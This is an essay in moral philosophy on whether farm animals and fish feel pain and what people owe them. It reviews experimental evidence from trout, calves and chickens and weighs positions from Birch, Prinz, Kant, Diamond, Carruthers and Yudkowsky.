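A well-known experiment on trout has been hard to repeat. In *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003) injected bee venom or weak acid into the lips of rainbow trout. These fish took about three hours to start eating again, compared with about eighty minutes for fish that were injected with salt water or only handled. Some rocked from side to side or rubbed their lips on the gravel, and Sneddon later found that morphine reduced this. Newby and Stevens (2008) also injected trout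 with acid, but their fish kept eating and did not rock or rub their lips. Sneddon replied that Newby and Stevens had used much stronger acid, which may have destroyed the nerve endings, and had not anaesthetised the fish first. That could be right, but if the result depends so much on the procedure, it is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2003.

Farmers often burn the horn buds off calves with a hot iron to stop horns from growing. *Conditioned place preference reveals ongoing pain in calves 3 weeks after disbudding* (Adcock and Tucker, 2020) provides evidence about how long the pain lasts. The study used 44 calves in four groups of eleven, which had undergone either disbudding or a sham procedure, either six hours or twenty days earlier. Each calf learned to associate one visual pattern with an injection of local anaesthetic and another with an injection of salt water, and then chose between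 the patterns.

After six hours, the burned calves tended to prefer the pattern paired with the anaesthetic. After twenty days, the sham calves avoided that pattern, presumably because the anaesthetic stings, but the burned calves did not. Adcock and Tucker conclude that relief made up for the sting in the burned calves, so their wounds must still have hurt. This inference is clever but indirect. The preference at six hours was only a tendency, and the case for pain at three weeks depends on the burned calves not avoiding the pattern.

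In *Pain and pessimism*, Neave and colleagues (2013) measured something like mood in calves. They trained seventeen calves to respond differently to red and white screens, only one of which brought a reward, then showed them shades of pink in between. After disbudding, the calves more often responded to these ambiguous shades as they did to the unrewarded colour. Depressed and anxious people also tend to interpret ambiguous signs pessimistically, which is why researchers take the test as a sign of how an animal feels.

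*Mood and personality interact to determine cognitive biases in pigs* (Asher and colleagues, 2016) found that pigs with a "reactive" temperament were more pessimistic in poorer housing, but that housing made little difference to bolder pigs. *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies of 22 species and found that animals in better conditions responded more optimistically on average, but the effect was small. The judgement bias test is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for finding out how a particular pig feels.

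One objection to all these results is that an unconscious system might produce them. The British philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, gives weight to trade-offs like those of hermit crabs, which tolerate stronger electric shocks before leaving a better shell. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and that people constantly adjust their balance without noticing. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, warn that some supposed signs of fish pain also occur in animals whose spinal cord is disconnected from the brain, and in humans who are unaware of the stimulus.

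The objection succeeds against anyone who treats one trade-off as proof of feeling. It has less force when several kinds of evidence occur together in a pig or a calf, whose brain resembles ours and evolved from the same ancestor's. A chess program also makes trade-offs, but it has no wounds and morphine does not change its play. Denying that a burned calf feels anything requires a theory of consciousness that excludes calves, as some theories do. The evidence is weaker for fish, because their brains differ more from ours and researchers have had trouble replicating the trout results. Diggles and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*, argue that scepticism remains the scientifically sound attitude to both groups.

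### The lame broiler

Modern broilers, the chickens farmers raise for meat, grow so fast that many become lame, and they spend much of their short lives sitting. An observer who sees one hobble a few steps and sit again will probably think its legs hurt. The observer is inferring this from how people limp, and could be wrong. A bird with a very heavy breast may walk badly for mechanical reasons, and may sit because it is tired or content.

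McGeown and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, timed birds on an obstacle course with and without the painkiller carprofen. Moderately lame birds took about 34 seconds without the drug and about 18 with it, while sound birds took 11. A painkiller should make no difference if weight and shape alone slow lame birds, so something else was slowing them too. But carprofen also reduces inflammation, so it might have helped a swollen joint bend more easily without relieving any felt pain.

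Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, trained lame and sound broilers to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen, and then let them choose between the two. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound ones, and it made up a larger share of what they ate the lamer they were. This is hard to explain by taste, because sound birds could taste the drug too. The lame birds seem to have learned that feed of one colour made them feel better.

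Siegel, Gustin and Katanbaf (2011), in *Motor ability and self-selection of an analgesic drug by fast-growing chickens*, gave birds a similar choice and did not find that those that moved badly sought out the drug. Perhaps their birds were less lame, or had not learned which feed brought relief, but these are guesses. The finding by Danbury and colleagues is therefore not settled, and citations of it should mention this study too.

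Some support comes from egg-laying hens, which often break the keel, the large bone that runs down the breast. In *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens with bone fractures*, Nasr and colleagues (2013) gave hens an opioid painkiller in one place and salt water in another. Hens with fractures later preferred the place where they had received the painkiller, but hens without fractures did not. Opioids can be pleasant in themselves, so the uninjured hens' lack of preference suggests that the injured hens were seeking pain relief, not just the drug's pleasant effects. A casual observer might have missed the injury, since a broken keel is much less obvious than a limp.

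An observer who thinks a lame broiler is in pain is probably right, though the experiments are better evidence of this than the limp is. The experiments leave uncertain how much it hurts, how many lame birds are in pain rather than mainly clumsy, and what pain is like for a chicken. The second premise of the argument against industrial farming requires only that these birds can feel pain.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

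In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which several hundred researchers have since signed. The signatories hold that there is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds, and at least a "realistic possibility" that all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects, have it too. They consider it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal. The declaration is evidence of what many experts think, not a new finding, but it shows that doubt about whether pigs and chickens have experiences is now a minority position.

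Birch, who helped to launch the declaration, had suggested in 2017 that precautions should begin once at least one species in an order shows at least one credible sign of sentience. An order is a large group of related species, such as the one containing chickens, turkeys and quail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Woodruff thought this standard too lenient and wanted many more independent signs, while Rachael Brown thought it too strict for cases in which several weak lines of evidence point the same way but none is convincing alone.

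In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch works out a fuller framework. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to show what might harm the animal and which precautions could help. Intelligence and brain size are not criteria. In his view, all adult vertebrates meet this standard, as do octopuses, crabs, lobsters and adult insects. Spiders, snails and insect larvae are "investigation priorities", for which the evidence falls short but more research might strengthen it.

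Birch's basic principle is that people should not cause gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. On his view, suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people have not taken proportionate precautions against it. It is negligent to expose a sentience candidate to the risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Birch proposes that panels of ordinary citizens, rather than scientists, decide what is proportionate, because that is a question of values. The panels would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than it needs to be, and consistent with how society treats similar cases. His suggestions to them include bans on octopus farming and on boiling animals alive without stunning them first.

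Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution alone does not tell anyone what to do, because what counts as cautious depends on which mistake one most wants to avoid. Someone who most fears hurting fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence that fish feel pain, while someone who most fears wronging the people who catch and eat fish will allow it until the evidence is strong. They find the second kind of caution in John Stuart Mill, who in effect made freedom the default and put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. Birch argues that denying sentience to a being that has it tends to lead to terrible harm, while wrongly attributing it usually does less damage. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that no one can compare the two harms without already knowing how much the animals feel.

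They also doubt that the panels would do what Birch wants. His proposed groups of 150 to 450 people are too large for everyone to take part in the discussion, the science is technical, and somebody has to choose which options the panel considers. Panels of humans would probably protect human customs, although Birch allows them to include representatives of animal interests. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong work out what full representation would mean. Insects are so numerous that, if there is a 10 per cent chance that they are sentient and each has a millionth of a human's sentience, a fair panel would have about a hundred members representing insects for every one representing people. They leave open whether to accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

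Their objections are strongest where the evidence is weak and the numbers are enormous, as with insects, and matter much less for a lame broiler or a burned calf. Mill's default requires enough reason to believe that an act harms another sentient creature, and there is enough reason to believe this of acts that hurt chickens, pigs and cattle. People who put freedom first and people who put animals first can therefore agree that these animals' pain has to count in decisions about how to farm them, though they may disagree about how much.

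Among farmed animals, the choice between the two kinds of caution matters most for fish. Stunning a farmed trout before killing it costs something, but people who live by catching fish would lose far more by giving them up. Someone unsure whether trout feel pain could reasonably require stunning now and ask for better evidence before banning the trade.

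## From recognising a mind to owing it consideration

The third premise of the argument against industrial farming is that anyone who can foresee that an act will make another being suffer needs an adequate reason to do it. Modelling an animal's mind could support this premise in three ways. It provides evidence that the animal can suffer. It makes people responsible, because someone who foresaw the suffering cannot claim not to have known about it. It may also give them a motive to care.

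None of these makes the animal matter in the first place. A farmer who burned off a calf's horn buds a century ago, and could not find out how long the wounds hurt, deserves less blame than one who ignores the evidence today, but his calf was in just as much pain. If animals had moral status only once somebody understood them, nobody could wrong an animal that scientists had not yet studied, and a farmer could avoid his duties by choosing not to learn about his animals.

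Some philosophers make moral status depend on relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that whether a creature counts depends deeply on the kinds of relations it can have with people. But a hen can be in someone's care without anyone understanding it, so even on Anderson's view its moral status does not depend on being understood.

### Knowledge without sympathy, and sympathy without a mind

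A farm manager who feels nothing for cattle can still accept, from veterinary research, that disbudding hurts calves. The calf's pain, which he knows about, is a reason for him to give it a painkiller. The American philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) makes a similar point about people in *Against Empathy*. Someone who knows that his words hurt a friend only because she told him can have grounds to reproach himself, even if he shares none of her hurt. Prinz argues that such an act is wrong because of the harm it does, not because of what anyone feels when judging it.

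A woman might feel deeply for a doll and be distraught when it falls into the fire. Her friends may owe her some tact, but nobody owes the doll anything. Kasperbauer notes that people do report empathising with trees and mountains. He also mentions farmers who remove cows' tails with tight rubber rings. One study found no sign of pain in the cows' behaviour or physiology, yet someone who pictures the procedure will probably wince. If the study is right, that person is wrong to think it hurts, though losing its tail may harm a cow in other ways, since it can no longer swat flies.

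The farm manager can have a duty to the calf even if, as one might object, he does not really judge it wrong to hurt the calf when he feels nothing about it. Prinz himself thinks that moral judgments consist of emotions such as anger and guilt, but that is a theory of what it takes to think an act wrong, not of what duties people have.

### Lions and zebras

Nobody thinks lions do wrong when they kill zebras. According to the predator objection, people therefore do no wrong when they kill animals for food. Some who make the objection say that killing prey is natural. Others say that animals which do not respect each other's lives cannot claim respect for their own.

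The usual reply is that a being can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. A baby does nothing wrong by pulling someone's hair, but it is still wrong for an adult to pull the baby's hair. *Animal Rights*, a handbook chapter, explains that a being unable to assess its own conduct can have rights without having duties, because rights reflect its interests and needs. Also, a lion has to eat meat, whereas the argument against industrial farming applies only to people who have good alternatives.

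A harder version of the objection is that if a zebra's suffering matters, people ought to protect zebras from lions, which strikes many as absurd. The third premise does not imply this, because it concerns only suffering that a person causes. Utilitarians cannot rely on this reply, since they think suffering is equally bad whoever causes it, and some philosophers do favour large-scale intervention in nature to reduce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue instead in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animals have a right to their own territory, free from invasion and paternalistic management. People who disagree about protecting zebras can still agree that the lion's blamelessness does not excuse a farmer who hurts a pig.

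### Whether theory of mind makes people responsible

Theory of mind seems necessary for being fully responsible for suffering, as Francescotti suggested for moral agency in general. A being that cannot represent another's pain might obey a rule against kicking dogs, but only as people obey a "keep off the grass" sign. One must have this ability, but need not use it, to be responsible. A farmer who never thinks about what his hens feel is negligent because he could have done so.

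The ability does not require sharing anyone's feelings. The unfeeling manager represents the calf's pain well enough to be responsible for it. Prinz notes that high-functioning autistic children seem to learn moral rules, although studies disagree about how much empathy they have.

Kindness may not even require theory of mind. Susana Monsó argues that an animal could be moved by another's distress without any concept of distress as a mental state. A dog that comforts a crying child might be an example, if the crying itself upsets the dog and makes it want to help. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals are "moral subjects", which act for moral reasons, such as concern for a companion in distress, without being responsible for what they do. Commenting on another of his proposals, Monsó says that the orthodox idea of a person describes something a being needs in order to be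 a moral agent, while Rowlands's idea, which concerns the unity of a mental life, describes something it needs in order to be a moral patient.

Theory of mind is also not sufficient for responsibility. The chimpanzee Sarah apparently understood what a man wanted, but she would not have been to blame for thwarting him. Responsibility also requires the ability to question one's own desires. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that an animal's attention is fixed on the world, while humans can also attend to their desires and ask whether these are good reasons to act. A lion that understood exactly how frightened a zebra was would hunt better, but it would be no more to blame if it could not ask whether to chase the zebra. A farmer can both foresee an animal's fear and ask whether his purpose justifies it.

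### The case for sympathy

David Hume believed that moral approval and disapproval depend on sympathy. By this he meant roughly what Prinz calls empathy, which is feeling an emotion that one takes another to have. In his 1739 account, a person notices the signs of a passion in someone's voice and gestures, and forms an idea of it so vivid that they begin to feel it too. Nothing in this mechanism restricts it to humans, though Hume thought it worked more easily between those alike in manners, character, country or language.

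The South African novelist J. M. Coetzee makes a bolder case through a fictional character in *The Lives of Animals*, his Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Elizabeth Costello, an elderly novelist, gives a lecture on animals at an American college. She thinks Nagel was wrong to doubt that people can imagine a bat's life. She argues that if people can briefly imagine being dead, which no one can experience, they can also imagine being a bat. She also says that the particular horror of the Nazi death camps was that the killers "refused to think themselves into the place of their victims".

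Costello retells the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiments on chimpanzees in Tenerife in the 1910s. A man stops feeding a chimpanzee called Sultan, hangs bananas above his pen and leaves him some crates. She imagines Sultan wondering why the man is starving him and what he has done to deserve it. These are the wrong thoughts, and Sultan stays hungry until he has the right one, which is to stack the crates and climb.

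The argument about the bat is weak, because people who imagine being dead may imagine it wrongly. There is also no evidence that Sultan wondered what he had done. But Sultan was certainly hungry if the man had stopped feeding him, and readers interested in whether apes can solve problems might never have thought about his hunger. Imagining an animal's situation can raise questions that researchers then answer by other means. Costello's remark about the camps also identifies a moral failing, since someone who refuses to consider what his victims feel is responsible for his ignorance.

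The American philosopher Lori Gruen includes a check on imagination in her account of "entangled empathy". As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a person responds to an animal's condition, then imagines being in its position while keeping in mind how the animal differs from her. She also considers the wider conditions that affect the animal. Someone who empathised with a hen in this way would not assume that it wants what a human would want, and would ask what hens do want and who designed its shed. *Understanding Others in an Alienating World*, a sympathetic commentary, raises some questions about Gruen's claim that traditional moral theory strips away the details that give lives meaning. Entangled empathy is a more reliable guide than an immediate emotional reaction, but much of its reliability comes from knowledge about the animal.

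### The case against relying on sympathy

Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgments are emotional but thinks Hume chose the wrong emotion. The victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable and desperate, while an onlooker who condemns the robber feels anger. A pickpocket's theft is wrong even if the victim has not yet noticed it and so feels nothing.

Prinz's more practical complaint is that empathy is biased towards people who are nearby, appealing or similar to oneself. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, people who empathised with one patient awaiting an organ transplant moved her ahead of others who had waited longer. The psychologist Paul Bloom is another prominent sceptic of empathy. Prinz sees more promise in "concern", a worry about another's welfare that need not match what the other feels. If a dog finds a box of chocolates, someone who empathises with it might share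 its delight, but someone concerned for it would take the box away because chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

Kasperbauer (2014), in *Rejecting Empathy for Animal Ethics*, thinks the research on animals does not support the idea that empathy is the main source of moral concern for them. The strongest study he found reported a correlation of 0.43 between people's general tendency to empathise and caring attitudes to animals, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two others reported 0.33 and 0.32.

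In an experiment by Shelton and Rogers (1981), people watched films of whaling. Those told to try to feel what the whales felt rated their willingness to help whales at 7.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for people given no instructions. The bloodiness of the film made more difference than the instruction.

The bias towards animals that resemble humans appears here too. When Scott Plous told people that someone had abused a monkey, a raccoon, a pheasant and a bullfrog, they showed stronger skin responses the more the animal resembled a human. Empathy also gives way under pressure. Sheridan and King repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a real puppy as the victim, and 77 per cent of participants gave it electric shocks, even though it sometimes howled. Costello's example of the death camps is also awkward, because the Nazi government passed ambitious laws to protect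 animals and said it wanted to strengthen compassion.

Kasperbauer concludes that advocates for animals should appeal to other moral emotions, above all anger, which makes people act. This conclusion goes further than his evidence. In the whale experiment, a single instruction to empathise seems to have made people more willing to help, and correlations of about 0.3 are modest but not negligible. Most of his evidence for anger concerns harm to humans, and he notes that researchers have not yet tested whether anger about animals has the same biases as empathy. People must also notice that an animal is suffering before they get angry about it, and many may notice through empathy.

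Other philosophers defend a more disciplined empathy. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, concede that empathy favours those close to us but think that people can correct this by reflection. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, similarly defends regulated empathy. *How the case against empathy overreaches* (2023) argues that the critics draw an unwarranted inference from evidence about people's capacity for empathy. These are good replies to anyone who wants to do without empathy altogether. But people can correct a bias against fish only if they already have some other reason to think that fish matter. For most people, that reason will be scientific evidence that fish feel pain.

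The dispute is therefore mainly about motives. *Admiring Animals* distinguishes two claims about empathy, that it lets people perceive an animal's moral status and that it moves them to act, and suggests admiration as an alternative to empathy. Admiration may help eagles and elephants, but it is less obvious that people would admire a broiler chicken too heavy to walk properly. The chicken's pain still gives the farmer a reason to change how he keeps it.

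### Duties about animals but not to them

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant would have denied that the broiler's pain gives anyone such a reason for the bird's own sake. He held that rational beings are persons, who exist as ends in themselves, and that everything else has value only as a means. In lectures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work breaks no duty to the dog. He still called the act inhuman, because people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. On this view people have duties regarding animals but owe them nothing directly.

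The British philosopher Peter Carruthers reached a similar conclusion in 1992 by treating morality as a set of rules that rational agents would agree on for living together. Animals cannot take part in such an agreement, so it gives them no rights, although Carruthers thought that someone who torments a cat shows a cruel character, which is bad for people too. More recently, Timothy Hsiao has defended eating meat by arguing that animals lack even the underlying capacity for reason, so their suffering has no moral weight of its own. Carl Cohen, according to *Animal Rights*, also held that animals have no rights, because they cannot make autonomous moral judgments, but he thought people ought not to make them suffer needlessly. Cohen could therefore accept the third premise.

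Regan objected that indirect views locate the wrong in the effects on people rather than in what is done to the animal. Suppose a man beats his dog, nobody ever finds out, and he is never unkind to a human being. Most people think he wrongs the dog. Kant could reply that the man damages his own humanity, even if he never harms anyone else. But beating a carpet doesn't make anyone cruel, so if beating a dog does, this is presumably because the man knows it hurts the dog and carries on.

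Defenders of the indirect view can reply that an act can corrupt a person without having a victim, since someone who spent his evenings torturing a very lifelike doll might also become callous. That may be true, but the reply implies that the dog and the doll have the same moral standing, although the dog feels the blows. Carruthers and Hsiao accept that animals have no standing of their own. The case of the secret beating cannot force them to give this up, but it does show how much others would have to accept to agree with them.

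Kant's view also depends on a psychological claim with mixed support. In a Scottish study that Kasperbauer cites, the correlation between empathy with animals and empathy with humans was only 0.26, and pet owners had more empathy with animals but not with humans. Another study found that people committed to animal welfare had more empathy with animals and less with humans. These studies measured empathy, so they do not settle whether cruelty spreads from animals to people. But if the only objection to cruelty is that it hardens those who commit it, the objection weakens as machines take over their work, and it would barely apply to a fully automated shed and slaughterhouse, however much the chickens suffered.

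### Humans with similar capacities

Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot weigh reasons or enter into agreements. Yet almost everyone thinks that people owe it to a baby itself not to hurt it. So the ability to reason cannot be necessary for having claims on others, and a pig's lack of it is not enough to show that people owe the pig nothing. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, or from species overlap. It implies that one popular reason for giving pigs no moral status would also exclude babies, but not that pigs and babies have the same status.

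Those who want to protect all humans but no animals have looked for a less direct link between moral status and reason. One proposal is that babies count because they will be able to reason one day, but this leaves out people who never will. Another, which *Animal Rights* credits partly to Carruthers, is that humans who cannot reason count because people who can reason value them. That seems to leave no protection for an orphan whom nobody cares about.

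Perhaps the most popular proposal is that humans belong to a kind whose members normally reason. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, rejects several versions of this. One difficulty is that the proposal makes an individual's moral claims depend on what others of its kind are like. If a pig were born with the mind of an adult human, the proposal would apparently give it no more protection than any other pig, since pigs do not normally reason.

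Some philosophers object to making the comparison at all, because they think it describes disabled people crudely and degrades them. Gruen and Robert Nozick have worried that it could lead people to treat disabled humans worse instead of treating animals better. This is a good reason to use babies as the example, as Bentham did, although the appeal to future reason applies better to babies than to any other humans. Someone could share Gruen and Nozick's worry and still think the reasoning correct, because the worry is about the argument's effects.

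Korsgaard argues for duties to animals from within Kant's own tradition. She agrees with him that only rational beings can make moral demands on each other. But when someone insists that others stop hurting him, she argues, he is asking them to respect a desire to avoid pain that he has because he is an animal, not because he can reason. He is asking them to treat an animal's natural concerns as valuable, so he has no good ground for dismissing the same concerns in a pig, even though the pig cannot make the demand for itself.

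A person's pain seems to count because it hurts, although a stricter Kantian could reply that it counts only because a rational being has chosen to care about it. People with toothache want it to stop because it hurts, without first deciding to value being free of it. A baby's toothache is bad in the same way, even though the baby has chosen nothing.

Korsgaard also says that people cannot hear an animal's cries as mere noise, any more than they can a person's words. This is too hopeful about how people behave, since many listeners do little better than chance at interpreting farm animals' calls. But her argument does not depend on it, because a trout that makes no sound could have the same claim to consideration if it feels pain.

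### Cora Diamond's complaint

The American philosopher Cora Diamond is a vegetarian who dislikes most arguments for vegetarianism. *Eating Meat and Eating People* (Diamond, 1978) starts from the fact that people do not eat their own amputated limbs or their dead, even when the dead were killed by lightning and the meat would be good. She explains this by the fact that people do not regard a person as something to eat, rather than by a right to life or an interest in avoiding pain. Singer's and Regan's arguments would allow a vegetarian to eat a cow killed by lightning, so she thinks they miss what matters most about not eating people.

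In her view, comparing capacities is the wrong way to find out what people owe to humans or to animals. Naming a child is one way of recognising the child as a human being, not a way of satisfying the child's interest in being named. People also name their pets, let them into the house and would not eat them, but not because pets have special capacities that pigs lack. People learn the difference between humans and animals partly by sitting at a table together and eating animals.

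Diamond would rather appeal to the idea of an animal as a "fellow creature", which she draws from poems and from ordinary habits such as feeding birds in winter. A fellow creature is a companion in mortal life, not just a biological relative. People may seek its company, pity it, or respect its independence. She compares this to George Orwell's experience in the Spanish Civil War, when he could not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Another soldier might have fired, but he would probably have understood why Orwell did not.

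If eating animals helps to teach people what an animal is, it is hard to see how a whole society could be wrong about how to treat them. Diamond raises a version of this worry about slavery. She observes that a slaveholder might think a neighbour foolish, but not mad, for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, whereas he would think him mad for freeing his cows. This suggests that even slaveholders partly recognised slaves as people, but withheld some of the treatment that this recognition called for. A society's own responses can therefore give its members grounds for criticising it. But the example also implies that those responses give much weaker grounds for criticising how it treats cows. *Fellow Creatures in Diamond's Moral Philosophy* discusses the related charge of quietism, that her approach leaves things as they are.

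Diamond admits that she has nothing to offer someone who has no feeling for animals as fellow creatures, and says that abstract principles of equality would not move such a person either. She may be right, but the unfeeling farm manager can have a reason to give the calf a painkiller even if no argument moves him. Diamond denies that anyone can get from "this thing can suffer" to "I ought not to make it suffer" without some richer idea of what the thing is. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett told her that this struck him as clearly false, and the case of the manager supports him. To see why he should treat the calf, the manager needs to know only that the wound hurts and that he can do something about it.

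Her account is more persuasive as an addition to the argument from suffering than as a replacement for it. She points out that people who regard animals as fellow creatures very often eat them, but think they must hunt them fairly or raise them without mistreating them. A friend of hers gives his pigs quite a good life, then shoots and butchers them himself with help from a neighbour and his own children. Treating a pig as one stage in the production of meat does not fit with regarding it as a fellow creature. Some philosophers who think that only pleasure and pain matter have suggested engineering farm animals that cannot feel pain. That would remove the objection from suffering but not Diamond's, because the animals would be even more completely a stage in production.

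## What kind of mind makes suffering or killing wrong

A pig engineered to feel no pain would still lose its life when a farmer shot it. Whether that loss is bad for the pig depends on what sort of mind a creature needs for death to harm it, which may differ from the sort it needs for pain to harm it. Many people who buy meat from well-kept animals seem to believe that a pig's mind makes it wrong to hurt the pig but not to kill it painlessly. A few writers argue that even ordinary pigs feel no pain, because feeling pain takes a kind of thinking that pigs can't do.

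### The claim that animal pain feels like nothing

Carruthers (1989), in *Brute Experience*, accepted that animals see, hear and avoid injury, but denied that any of this feels like anything to them.

1. Some experiences are nonconscious, and a nonconscious experience does not feel like anything.
2. An experience is conscious only if the creature can think about it consciously, in thoughts that it could also think about in turn.
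3. Dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs and chickens do not have thoughts of this kind.
4. A pain that does not feel like anything has no claim on anyone's sympathy.

Therefore the pains of these animals have no claim on anyone's sympathy.

To support the first premise, Carruthers describes a driver on a familiar road who is deep in thought about his work. He steers round a double-parked lorry and a moment later cannot remember it. He must have seen the lorry, or he would have hit it, but he was not aware of seeing it. Carruthers also cites blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the brain's main visual area. Patients insist that they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when asked, they can guess the slope of a line there remarkably well, and they can often catch a ball thrown from that side.

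The second premise is supposed to explain these cases. The sight of the lorry guided the driver's hands but was not available to his conscious thoughts, and blindsight patients have no spontaneous thoughts about the objects they guess at. Philosophers call this a higher-order theory, because it holds that a mental state is conscious when the creature is able to have further thoughts about it. In 1989 the best-known version required only that the state cause a belief that one is in it. Carruthers thought this too weak. Someone might notice in the middle of an argument that he has been calling the members of some philosophical school "we" and getting angry on their behalf. He already believed that he shared their view, but he did not consciously hold it until then.

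To support the last premise, Carruthers imagined a woman who is never conscious of pain in her legs. When someone sticks pins in her feet, she grimaces, groans and tries to make them stop, but she sincerely reports that she feels nothing. Carruthers thought that a doctor who knew this should treat other accident victims before her, even if she was screaming the loudest. He applied the same reasoning to animals, concluding that nobody deserved criticism for being indifferent to the pain of factory-farmed animals, and that it was objectionable to campaign for less efficient farming for their sake.

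The premise about conscious thought is the weakest. The driver's glimpse of the lorry differs from his conscious experiences in several ways. It did not hold his attention, he could not remember it, and he could not use it for anything beyond the next turn of the wheel. Any of these might be the reason it felt like nothing. A burned calf's pain apparently affects which place the calf prefers weeks after the injury, and in this way it is much more like a person's toothache than the sight of the lorry. Some philosophers also reject the example. According to *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness* (Barcellos, 2025), Michael Tye thinks that the driver saw the lorry consciously and merely failed to notice that he was seeing it.

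Carruthers considered two rival explanations of what makes experiences conscious. One was that they are conscious when they enter short-term memory, which he rejected because some short-term memory is itself unconscious. The other was that they are conscious when they are available to the whole organism, which he rejected because it would make earthworms conscious. But this second objection assumes that earthworms feel nothing, and a theory of consciousness ought to help answer whether they do. *Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) objects more generally that he leaves his premises undefended, and compares his position with Descartes's.

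Tye prefers to reason from similar effects to similar causes. When a rose thorn pricks a person, pain makes them pull away and protect the injured part. If a dog does the same in the same situation, Tye argues, we should conclude that it feels pain too, unless we have a reason not to. Carruthers later replied that this works only if we already know which human behaviour comes from conscious states, and that only a theory of consciousness can tell us that.

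His reply is somewhat convincing for vision, because blindsight shows that people can do a good deal with visual information they are not aware of, but it is less so for pain. Carruthers admitted that he knew of no real person like Mary, who shows nearly the full range of pain behaviour without feeling pain. His nearest real-life example was a soldier who jerks his hand from a hot gun barrel without noticing the burn, and he conceded that this might be only a reflex. People can show single signs of pain without feeling it, but we know of no case in which someone guards a wound for days and seeks out painkillers while feeling no pain.

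Carruthers's own account of how nerves carry pain also counts somewhat against him. Patients given some kinds of morphine say that their pain is as intense as before but no longer bothers them. He explained this by proposing two nerve pathways. A fast one to the higher centres of the brain lets people locate a pain and tell it from others, and a slower one to the older limbic system makes them want it to stop. If this is right, pain bothers people because of an ancient part of the brain that other mammals also have. Carruthers could answer that wanting the pain to stop must itself be conscious before it matters, but reflection still does not seem to be what makes pain unpleasant.

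### Babies and self-models

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, has reached a similar conclusion by considering self-models, a mind's representations of its own states. He thinks chickens feel nothing because their brains do not model themselves in enough detail for there to be someone who feels the pain. *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, a critical forum post, quotes him as seriously considering the possibility that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is.

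*Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why* compares the disagreement over whether experience depends on reflection to a disagreement about a refrigerator light. Most people assume that experience is always there and that reflection lets them notice it, as opening the door lets them see a light that was already on. On Yudkowsky's view, reflection produces the experience, as opening the door turns on the light, and people wrongly assume that it was there all along.

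Yudkowsky and Carruthers both accept that their arguments apply to newborn babies. Yudkowsky would be "fairies-in-the-garden shocked" to learn that a newborn was sentient, but he would still be very averse to hurting one, because the injury might make the child's later, conscious life worse. In 1989, Carruthers presumed that babies' pains are nonconscious. He called sympathy for them a useful fiction, like talking to infants as if they could understand, because sympathy affects the people they will become.

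These explanations do not cover a baby who will die before becoming a person. Suppose a newborn with a fatal illness has a week to live and needs a painful procedure to help it breathe. The pain cannot damage a person the baby will later become, so neither Carruthers nor Yudkowsky has given a reason, for the baby's own sake, to use an anaesthetic. Nearly everyone would think the doctors owed the baby one. They could reply that nearly everyone is mistaken, and the example does not prove them wrong. But they need strong evidence for a theory with this consequence, and Yudkowsky's critics complain that he has not given an argument that self-modelling is necessary. The critical post asks why he picks out self-modelling when brains also combine information from different senses, predict what will happen next and learn from reward. Its author gives Yudkowsky's theory a probability of about 15 per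 cent.

One argument for the link starts from the way scientists discovered unconscious perception, which was by relying on what people report. If a patient pays attention and sincerely denies seeing something, researchers conclude that the patient had no conscious experience of it, even if the eyes and brain clearly registered it. This makes sense if a conscious experience is one that a person can at least potentially notice having. But a person's denial is evidence because people can normally notice what they feel. If chickens cannot notice their own experiences, their failure to notice pain is not evidence that they feel none.

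A reader defending Yudkowsky in the comments on the critical post offers a different argument. He suggests that Yudkowsky starts by asking what process in the brain causes people to say that they are conscious. Someone who has worked out that process can check whether animals have it, much as someone who understands a watch's gears can be confident about what moves its hands. The defender thinks the process would have other effects, which we see in humans but not in chickens. He mentions the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise that a mark it sees in a mirror is on its own body, as a rough proxy for one part of the process.

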